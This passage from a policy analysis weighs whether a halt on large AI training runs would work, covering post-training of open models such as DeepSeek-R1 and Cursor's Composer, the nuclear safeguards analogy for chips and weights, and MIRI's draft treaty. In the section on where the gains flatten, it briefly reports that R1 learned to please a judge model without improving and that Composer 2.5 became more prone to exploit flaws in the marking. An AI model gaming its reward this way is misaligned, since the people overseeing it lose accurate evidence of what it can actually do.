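| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

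This took Composer 2 close to one of the best closed models of the time, at least in Cursor's software. The CursorBench result deserves some scepticism, since Cursor built the test from its own engineers' sessions and trained the model in the same software. Composer 2 scored less than a point above the 73.0% that Moonshot reported for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, but 11 points above Moonshot's figure of 50.8% on Terminal-Bench.

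Unlike R1's, Cursor's added training was not cheap. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that, according to Cursor vice president Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Cursor had therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had on the base. It had also built systems that could run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once for the model to train on, which only a well-funded company can do.

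In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights, with 25 times as many artificially generated coding problems. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* gives its score on SWE-bench Multilingual as 79.8%, up from 73.7% two months earlier. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This time, Cursor attributed 85% of the compute to its own additional training, which would be nearly six times the base model's share.

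Composer is probably the closest example of what developers would do during a halt, when no better base model would be available. Its developers improved one set of published weights twice within a few months and reached the frontier in programming, but this took several times more compute than training the base model.

### Where the gains flatten

Reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes being right. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one over another. A base model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will produce at least one correct answer in a group of 16 about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). At one in a hundred, this falls to 15%, and at one in a thousand, to under 2%. Learning to solve easier problems can help a model solve harder ones, but a weak base model still learns slowly or not at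 all. Epoch AI gives the same reason for thinking that most of the difficulty in producing R1 was in getting a base model as good as V3.

DeepSeek ran into this problem itself. In its early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights repeatedly failed to improve on AIME, while those with 32 billion or more improved greatly. Size was not the only factor, because a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics did benefit from the same method, reaching 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version. Cursor found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. It gave an open Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then applied identical reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that had learned the code better earned more reward. Rush concludes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that, for Cursor, better pre-training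 leads to better results from reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If it only improves reliability, training can't take a fixed base model beyond what it can already solve when given many attempts. To test this, Cursor tracked both the average score and the best of several attempts during Composer 2's training, and both rose. This is evidence against such a limit, though it comes from one company's tests on tasks similar to the training data.

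There are signs of diminishing returns, though. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's report, gives scores for each stage of training. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, and R1, after all the later stages, solved 79.8%. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, the success rate rose from 17% for R1-Zero to 33% for the last intermediate version, but the final round of reinforcement learning added only one more point. Guo and colleagues call the final round's gains in mathematics and programming marginal. That is fair for those two tests, but the Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in the same round.

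Cursor's earlier models support the same conclusion. The company used 20 times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Composer 1.5 as on Composer 1, but the CursorBench score rose only from 38.0 to 44.2. Composer 2, which used Kimi as its base and had extra pre-training, scored another 17 points higher. Cursor changed several things at once, so how much the better base contributed is unknown.

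Reinforcement learning also works better for some abilities than others. R1's SimpleQA score shows that it hardly improved at recalling facts, because practising on mathematics problems doesn't teach a model about the world. A search tool can supply many missing facts, and further pre-training can add more. Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to mark answers. When DeepSeek used a second model to judge helpfulness, R1 could learn to score well with the judge without getting better, and in one experiment its reward went up while its programming got worse. The company therefore kept that part of the training short. Cursor similarly warned that training Composer 2.5 on so many synthetic tasks had made it more prone to exploit flaws in the marking.

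But some apparent limits on a model's improvement only reflect training that nobody has done yet. DeepSeek attributed R1's small gain on software engineering to the time it takes to run and check such tasks, which had kept it from using reinforcement learning on them at scale. A year later Cursor was doing that, with much better results.

Developers' move to larger base models is the clearest sign that they expect the gains from a fixed base to end. Cursor announced with Composer 2.5 that it was training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. Relying on a Chinese company's weights had also become a political problem, which gave Cursor another reason to want its own base. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after SpaceX had bought the company, Cursor told two committees of the US House of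 Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek was more direct, concluding that going beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models", together with larger-scale reinforcement learning. Because developers keep moving to better bases, nobody has watched a fixed one until it stopped improving.

### What a halt would stop

A halt on large pre-training runs would stop the supply of better base models, which would eventually slow every other kind of improvement. Reinforcement learning would produce smaller gains than it would from a better base, and developers of small models would have no stronger teacher models once they had caught up with the existing ones. Gains in broad knowledge would probably slow the most.

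The halt would not stop anyone from fine-tuning published models, improving agent software, merging models or spending more compute on each answer. Nor would it stop a project the size of R1's, which needed 512 chips for less than two weeks. Such projects could make released models more capable in mathematics, programming and other fields with checkable answers well after the halt began. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by the time its peer-reviewed paper came out in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

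Whether the rule would restrict projects on Cursor's scale depends on its wording. If it covered only new models trained from scratch, Cursor could keep improving Kimi with several times the compute used to train it. If it counted all the compute ever used to train a model, including its base, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a large open model for three hours could break the law. A limit on the compute each developer adds would exempt the hobbyist and, if the threshold were low enough, cover work like Composer, but it would still allow R1. Some proposals therefore restrict post-training itself, and the most detailed is MIRI's draft treaty.

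## Nuclear safeguards as a model: enriched uranium, chips and weights

Many plans for limiting AI borrow from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. The comparison works fairly well for chips, which are scarce, hard to make and easy to count, but much less well for weights, which people can copy for almost nothing.

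### How nuclear safeguards work

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is usually getting the fissile material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need, and raising that share (enrichment) takes a large and expensive plant. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in reactors, but a country must then separate it from the used fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN, tracks this material. Most countries have agreed to declare all of it, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. They take a plant's stock at the start of a period, add what the plant received or produced, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. They also seal containers, use surveillance equipment and take samples, because a country could replace stolen fuel with dummies or borrow material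 from another site during an inspection.

How closely they look depends on two figures. The significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which a country might be able to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235). The conversion time is how long the country would need to turn its material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it already had the facilities and the other components. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these estimates:

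- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form
- 1 to 3 weeks for oxides and other unused compounds and mixtures of the same materials
- 1 to 3 months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel
- 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20% enrichment

Inspectors need to check highly enriched uranium more often than reactor fuel because they have to discover a theft while other countries still have time to respond.

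Checking what countries declared was not enough, because the agency found undeclared material at undeclared sites in some of them. In 1997 it drew up an additional protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places. The system now covers most of the world but still has large gaps. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

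### Uranium, chips and weights side by side

| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Scarce, because enrichment is slow and expensive | Scarce, because few factories can make them | The first copy of a frontier model is very expensive; after release, copies are unlimited |
| Concentration of supply | A small number of countries enrich uranium | A few companies, with only one at some steps | Tens of developers near the frontier, but anyone can pass on a released model |
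| Detectability | Radioactive, so instruments can find it | Not radioactive, but large clusters use a lot of power and need cooling | A file, which looks like any other data |
| Countability | Inspectors can weigh and measure it | Inspectors can count chips and check serial numbers | Nobody can count the copies |
| Cost of copying | Every kilogram needs its own enrichment | Every chip needs its own manufacture | Almost nothing |
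| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a bomb, and partly in a reactor | No, though chips wear out and become obsolete | No |
| Can anyone recall it? | Yes, a country can ship it abroad or dilute it | Yes, a government can seize it | Not after release |

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rated chips high for detectability, countability, concentration of supply and excludability (how easily an owner can keep others from using something). They rated trained models low for detectability and countability, and medium for excludability. The medium rating seems right for a model on a company's own servers but much too high for one that anybody can download.

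Use consumes enriched uranium but not chips or weights. The IAEA can stop tracking uranium once a reactor has consumed it or somebody has diluted it beyond use, so part of its task eventually ends. A chip can start a new training run the day after finishing one, so inspectors would have to watch it for its whole working life, and weights last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### Why governments would start with chips

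Sastry and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and several universities, make the fullest case for controlling AI through compute. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are difficult to control. Data and algorithms spread freely once published, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical, and two developers can't use the same computing power at the same time. A chip's owner can also cut off a user by disconnecting it.

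Large clusters are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Inspectors could leave almost everyone else alone, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Similarly, countries can ask the IAEA to exempt the few grams of nuclear material inside some measuring instruments.

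The supply chain is the other reason to start with chips. Several steps depend on very few companies:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data fast enough to keep it busy.
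- Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in 2023.

In this respect, chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. New suppliers of advanced chipmaking equipment would also take a long time to appear, since extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

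Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). He adds that governments needn't commit to either yet, because tightening today's export controls would keep the option open. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares compute with fissile material, on the grounds that the amount of compute largely determines a model's capabilities, as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. The comparison is too simple, because the IAEA has used the same 25-kilogram figure for decades, while the compute needed to match a given model falls every year, as DeepSeek-V3 showed.

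### Weights as the finished product

Advocates of the analogy disagree on what corresponds to enriched uranium. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, it is the chips. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and data centres to enrichment plants. On this comparison, the trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium.

The second version is more accurate, and it gives less support to relying on chip counts. Everyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of the chip hours spent training it. Sastry and colleagues accept this and call the release of weights a significant threat to any non-proliferation system based on compute. They recommend strong security for unreleased weights, and rules on release before highly capable weights become widely available. They wrote this in February 2024, and the recommendation now makes sense only for models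 beyond those already published.

Publishing a base model shortens the time available to respond to whatever people can do by post-training it. At the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, an H100 performs about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 20,000 of these chips about 195 days, or 100,000 chips about 39 days. Inspectors who visited every month would have a fair chance of catching either run. R1's main reinforcement-learning runs took 512 chips less than 12 days. R1 was not a weapon, but those runs took about as long as the IAEA's conversion time for highly enriched uranium metal.

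### The US rule on model weights

The US government tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on the worldwide spread of advanced chips that included the first export classification for weights. The classification covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any open-weight model then available had used.

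The exemptions mattered more than the threshold:

- Published weights were exempt, whatever their training compute. The bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being.
- Closed models were exempt if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free.
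- Models that others had built from published weights were exempt if the additional training stayed within an allowance, which was at least 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero would have used up about a twentieth of that.

Under these terms, each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from the controls. The bureau's approach was realistic, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download, but it let whichever developer published the best open model, in any country, determine how far the controls reached.

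The bureau never enforced the classification. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Controls on chips stayed, but the administration loosened these too in December, when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25% fee.

The episode is weak evidence about whether governments can restrict publication, because the bureau chose not to try. It does show that Washington preferred to let American companies publish, even while writing its strictest rules on AI exports. A ban would face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, though it is unsettled whether that protection extends to model weights.

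### A published design or a stock of uranium?

Much about how nuclear weapons work has been public for decades, yet few countries have built one. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research finding that design information alone is often not enough to get the bomb. If published weights were like a published design, open release would worry a treaty's inspectors much less, since they could concentrate on the scarce material.

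Weights resemble a bomb design in some ways. They are information that costs nothing to copy, and they do nothing without hardware. A very large model is of little use without many chips, so inspectors who know where the chips are can limit how many copies anyone runs. But someone with a bomb design still has to enrich the uranium, while for someone with a trained model the most expensive work is already done, and running a single copy takes far less computing power than training it did.

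The analogy therefore depends heavily on the size of the model. A model that needs racks of data-centre chips is more like a weapon design, because anyone who has the file still needs scarce hardware to use it. One that runs on a laptop is more like enriched uranium, since its owner needs nothing else that a government could plausibly ration. Compression and better algorithms gradually bring capabilities that once needed a data centre to laptops.

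How much control over chips can do after a model's weights are released depends on the kind of harm. One copy of the model might be enough to help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, and no limit on large clusters would prevent that. Automating AI research would probably take thousands of copies working for months, which needs a data centre, so control over chips can still help limit it.

Chips are harder to monitor than uranium. They aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find them with the detectors that pick up smuggled nuclear material. Gomes describes a network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. An inspector can also infer a good deal about uranium's intended use from its enrichment level, since power reactors seldom need more than a few per cent uranium-235,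 whereas the same chips can run a hospital's software or a forbidden training run.

### Objections to controlling compute

Some critics reject the analogy even for chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports the argument of one sceptic, Mueller, that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling nearly all networked computers. The reply is that frontier developers still train in large clusters. In the work Ansari cites, the biggest models that start-ups had pre-trained over ordinary internet connections had about 10 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Ansari still takes the objection seriously and thinks large training runs could stop being easy to detect within a decade.

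Another critic, Hooker, argues that fixed compute thresholds are short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Sastry and colleagues largely concede that better algorithms and cheaper hardware will weaken any control on compute. They recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, and they see controls as a way to delay the spread of capabilities so that society has time to prepare defences. That is a good answer as long as developers keep their weights private, but a single release of a frontier model could end the delay for everyone with enough chips to run it.

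Gomes accepts the case for controls on chips but would leave the publication of weights mostly free. He would build safeguards into the hardware so that chips could confirm what they were running, log training runs and limit unverified work. A multilateral body loosely modelled on the IAEA would oversee this. His proposal would preserve the benefits of openness, but it depends on chips that nobody has made. He also recognises that people could go on running small models on hardware they already own.

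Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the graphics processors needed for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. The NPT offered benefits to countries that gave up the bomb, including help with peaceful nuclear technology. For countries with few chips, free open models are probably the closest equivalent in AI. A treaty that ended open releases would need to offer these countries something else, such as cheap access to hosted models, but many would see hosted access as a poor replacement because the host could cut them off.

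Governments also accepted nuclear inspections because they were afraid. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher, and that states then agreed to an unprecedented degree of international control. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit on AI would have similar fears about it. This assumption is reasonable for working out how such an agreement should end, but it does not explain how governments would come to feel that way.

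Sastry and colleagues note that the nuclear system grew over decades, largely in response to crises. Waiting for a crisis would be much worse with AI. Inspectors could still find the uranium after a nuclear scare, but if governments agreed on controls only after an AI disaster, the weights of the model involved might already be on thousands of private machines.

The chip bottleneck may not last that long either. Ansari cites estimates that adding metering and enforcement to chips would take 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread through the world's data centres. Work that began now would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Chipmaking is concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on such features, but he expects that concentration to weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. These dates are rough, since experts disagree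 about how far behind China's chipmakers are. Governments could also bring the date forward themselves, since a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari discusses, found that very strict export controls can speed up the rival country's own chip industry.

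## The MIRI draft agreement and other plans to restrict open release

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete treaty text with notes on every article. The treaty would halt work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last decades. Enforcement would depend mainly on chips.

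Three of the four people who wrote the MIRI draft agreement had concluded in an earlier study that most plans for a halt must restrict open release. But the agreement has no rule on publishing weights, probably because its limits on training are so low that few dangerous new models would exist to publish.

### What the treaty would limit

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections and adjusts the detailed rules. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the NPT.

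The main limits are:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took.
- Post-training would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP per run, which the researchers intend for models that predate the agreement.
- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to submit its code, give supervised access to its training data, and use only methods on an approved list.
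- Smaller runs would need no permission.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.
- Governments would ban or monitor research that could bring ASI closer or make violations harder to detect.

The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. MIRI's researchers would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training.

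The MIRI draft agreement sets the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because very few individuals own that many. It estimates that such a cluster would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that speed it would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days. An unmonitored cluster of legal size is therefore a poor way to train a new model but a fairly practical way to modify an existing one, at least if its chips have enough memory for the model.

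### What the text says about weights

No article forbids or protects publishing weights. The closest rule is in Article VIII, which bars member countries from sharing banned research, including by publishing it. Restricted research includes methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or dramatically reduce the compute they need, and the technical body would decide which of these methods to ban and which only to monitor. If such research were banned, a company that found another training method as effective as DeepSeek's would break the treaty both by working on it and by publishing it. Article VIII does not mention the weights of the resulting model.

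The training limits would partly make up for this omission. If nobody can train a model above 10^24 FLOP, no new models above that level can be released, and MIRI's researchers do not expect smaller models to be dangerous as long as training methods stay roughly as they were in mid-2025. But the training limits would not cover two kinds of release.

One gap in the MIRI draft agreement is the release of closed models that already exist. Companies would still have their best models when the treaty took effect, and nothing in the text would clearly stop them from publishing the weights afterwards. In Article I, countries promise not to permit activities that materially advance towards ASI, but only activities "as described in this Agreement", and publication is not among them. A short clause requiring countries to declare these models and keep their weights private would close the gap.

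The other is a small model with a dangerous speciality, such as designing pathogens. The treaty is about ASI and leaves this problem mostly to other measures. An appendix on immediate steps for governments suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and their evaluation, covering risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't specify what the standards should require.

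Either country's inspectors could withhold approval for a training run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could in principle turn down a developer that planned to release the model's weights. The draft agreement doesn't instruct them to consider release plans.

### Models that already exceed the limit

Many existing models used more training compute than the treaty would allow for a new one. MIRI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, or four and five times the limit. Anyone can download both models. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 38 times the limit. The researchers count between 50 and 100 models above the limit as of mid-2025.

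They note that arms treaties have often set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. These precedents support setting a low limit, but those governments could get rid of their surplus weapons, while no government can delete every copy of an openly released model such as R1.

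The treaty would let people keep using existing models, for three reasons. First, according to the notes to Article IV, so many weights are already public that preventing their use is not feasible, although preventing large modifications through post-training is. Second, MIRI's researchers thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance ASI substantially just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training, which is much easier to check. Third, they want to preserve the benefits of current AI. Data centres could continue to run existing services under supervision, which would also give countries a reason to join.

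The first reason is weaker for very large models, which need the data centres that inspectors would be watching. The second depends entirely on the date. The researchers say that once running a model can cause a catastrophe, or a model can automate much of AI research, governments will have to control inference too, and that this might be impossible. They use this as an argument for acting early. But it also means their treaty suits the open models of 2025, and a single sufficiently capable release before the treaty takes effect could make its main compromise unsafe.

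### Would the post-training limit stop another R1?

The limit of 10^23 FLOP would clearly stop a project like Cursor's, which used several times as much compute as was used to train the base model. Whether it would stop DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero depends on how inspectors count compute.

In the chip hours that DeepSeek reported, its chips could have performed at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times the limit. But the treaty counts the operations actually performed, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers. The model uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, with roughly two operations per weight. Writing a token and then learning from it takes about four times as many operations as a single pass through the model, or 3 × 10^11. If the answers averaged between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, the total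 is between 0.6 × 10^22 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

This rough estimate is well below 10^23 and close to the point where monitoring starts. DeepSeek might therefore have been able to do this work legally if inspectors from both countries had approved it and its method had been on the list. The draft agreement would need a lower limit to be sure of blocking another R1-Zero, which would put more ordinary fine-tuning under inspection.

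The limit also applies to each run. The draft defines a training run broadly but doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same weights count together. If they don't, a developer could split a large project into several smaller runs, so negotiators would have to settle this.

### The limits on research

MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as R1 within the 10^24 limit after about 15 months, and one as good as Llama 3.1 405B after a little over three years. A single discovery can save more than a typical year of progress. According to the same source, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

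If this continued, consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try. They propose instead to restrict research on better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

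The obvious objection to restricting research is the loss of useful science. MIRI's researchers agree that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea" and say they are not happy to propose them. They argue that AI capability comes from both compute and methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. This argument is sound if one accepts that a long halt is necessary. But they also expect "negligible collateral damage" outside AI, which seems optimistic, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may well do the same for a general one.

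Published weights make the research limits more important, because someone who discovers a better way to post-train a model can immediately apply it to any open model without a large training run. Published weights also make the limits harder to enforce, because many more people have a good model to experiment on.

American law offers an uncertain precedent for such restrictions. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. The researchers also cite the export rules that treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996, an awkward example because encryption software spread around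 the world anyway.

### Other plans

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the compute thresholds in MIRI's draft with those in three other plans:

- *A Narrow Path* is the licensing plan by Miotti and colleagues.
- *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, the head of FLI, argues that people should not build AI that could replace them.
- *Building the Pause Button*, a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a system for halting large training runs worldwide. Koopmanschap is one of its authors.

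PauseAI, a campaign group, has a simpler proposal that takes GPT-4 as its reference point, as FLI's 2023 letter did.

| Plan | Bans training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Other rules that would affect open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | People may keep using existing models; no rule on publishing weights |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | Cloud companies check their customers; chips need licences to keep working |
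| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Changes that increase a model's capabilities need a licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Developers of powerful models face stricter liability |
| PauseAI | Models more powerful than GPT-4, unless proven safe | No figure | An international agency approves deployment |

The compute thresholds for the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. R1 and gpt-oss-120B would exceed only MIRI's threshold. Training Llama 3.1 405B would be illegal under both the MIRI draft and the Pause Button plan, and would require permission under *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

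The higher a plan sets the compute threshold for its ban, the more it needs a rule on releasing weights. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, companies could still train models with more than 20 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If they could also publish the weights, the plan would permit a steady supply of much stronger open models. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence for such models, which could include conditions on publication.

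*A Narrow Path* also requires a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however little compute they take. The rule would cover somebody who improves a downloaded model at home, a case that a FLOP threshold would miss, but probably only companies and other visible organisations would apply for a licence.

*Keep the Future Human* would work partly through the courts. Developers would face stricter liability for their models and what the models do, and executives could face personal liability and, in the worst cases, criminal charges. Ordinary liability rules would still apply to models that are weak, narrow in purpose, or below a compute threshold. That threshold would be at least ten times lower than the plan's caps, so for training it would be 10^26 FLOP or less. R1 would qualify for this exemption. A company that published a model above the threshold could be liable for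 harm done by people it doesn't know and can't stop. That might discourage publication almost as effectively as a ban, though it would have less effect on developers beyond the reach of the courts.

### Banning publication directly

In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, in a report that the US State Department had commissioned, urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. It also recommended making it illegal to train models above a certain level of compute. The government did not follow the advice on weights, and its export rule of January 2025 exempted weights that had been published.

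A ban on publishing weights would be easier to enforce than most of MIRI's draft agreement, because publishing is a public act and most developers of leading open models are identifiable companies. A ban in one country would do little, though, as long as developers elsewhere kept publishing.

The threshold for a publication ban also has to be right the first time. Governments can lower a training limit that proves too high and stop the next model, but models already published under too high a limit remain available. Falling compute requirements make it likely that a threshold will be too high. Tests of the finished model would be a better basis for restrictions than compute. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar approach, a tiered system in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on demonstrated safety and on the risks in context. Such a system is harder to agree on internationally,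 since governments can dispute a test result more easily than a FLOP count, but it would leave most open models unrestricted.

### Competition, power and countries that stay out

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, and impose costs on industry. They say less about competition between companies. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a critique of Anthropic's proposals for regulation, argues that thresholds mean newcomers need permission to compete at the frontier. Established companies already pay for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators, so a law that requires these things gives them an advantage. Their customers lose when regulation delays or excludes cheaper rivals, such as GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that companies can run themselves.

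This criticism fits licensing plans better than a flat ban, which would stop the established companies too. But MIRI's treaty would still favor those companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling their pre-treaty models while no newcomer could legally train anything comparable. Existing open models would be their main remaining competition, so people who worry about monopoly have good reason to insist that a treaty leave those models alone.

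Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips, training runs and researchers would help authoritarian governments. MIRI's researchers concede that parts of their treaty could be misused this way, but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever builds a superintelligence that obeys them could gain unrivalled power, and one to ten people might control it. They suggest keeping the treaty's powers narrow, open to scrutiny and under several countries' control.

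That reply is a strong argument against the current race, but it does not settle how the coalition should work. Two governments would hold the vetoes, and their inspectors would decide which training runs could proceed in every member country. A country without a seat on the council would have little say over the limits on its developers, and open models would be among the few advanced AI systems it could use without either government's consent.

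The treaty would also bind only the countries that sign it. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition, and could impose sanctions on a country that pursued ASI. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb that country's data centres. The researchers cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

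These measures might well deter an outsider from training a forbidden model, but they would not help once it had published one. Bombing the data centre would not remove the weights from computers in member countries. Under the current text, people in those countries could legally download the model, run it and post-train it with up to 10^23 FLOP. To cover this case, the treaty would need a rule for foreign releases, most likely one requiring hosting sites and cloud companies in member countries to refuse the model. That would at least keep it away from most businesses.

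MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They outline a gradual approach that starts with joint declarations by the United States and China, then adds confidential yearly reports on high-consequence AI systems, and then sets binding limits. The early stages would not restrict releases, so developers could publish stronger models until the limits took effect.

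### When the limits would end

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. MIRI's researchers suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has demonstrated success for years and experts agree that its methods would work on ASI. Their other conditions are strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Members would review the treaty every three years.

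Open weights complicate the condition on proliferation, because governments could secure new models but could never bring already published ones under control. If negotiators interpreted the condition as covering every capable model, the treaty could never end. A sensible version would cover only models trained after the halt.

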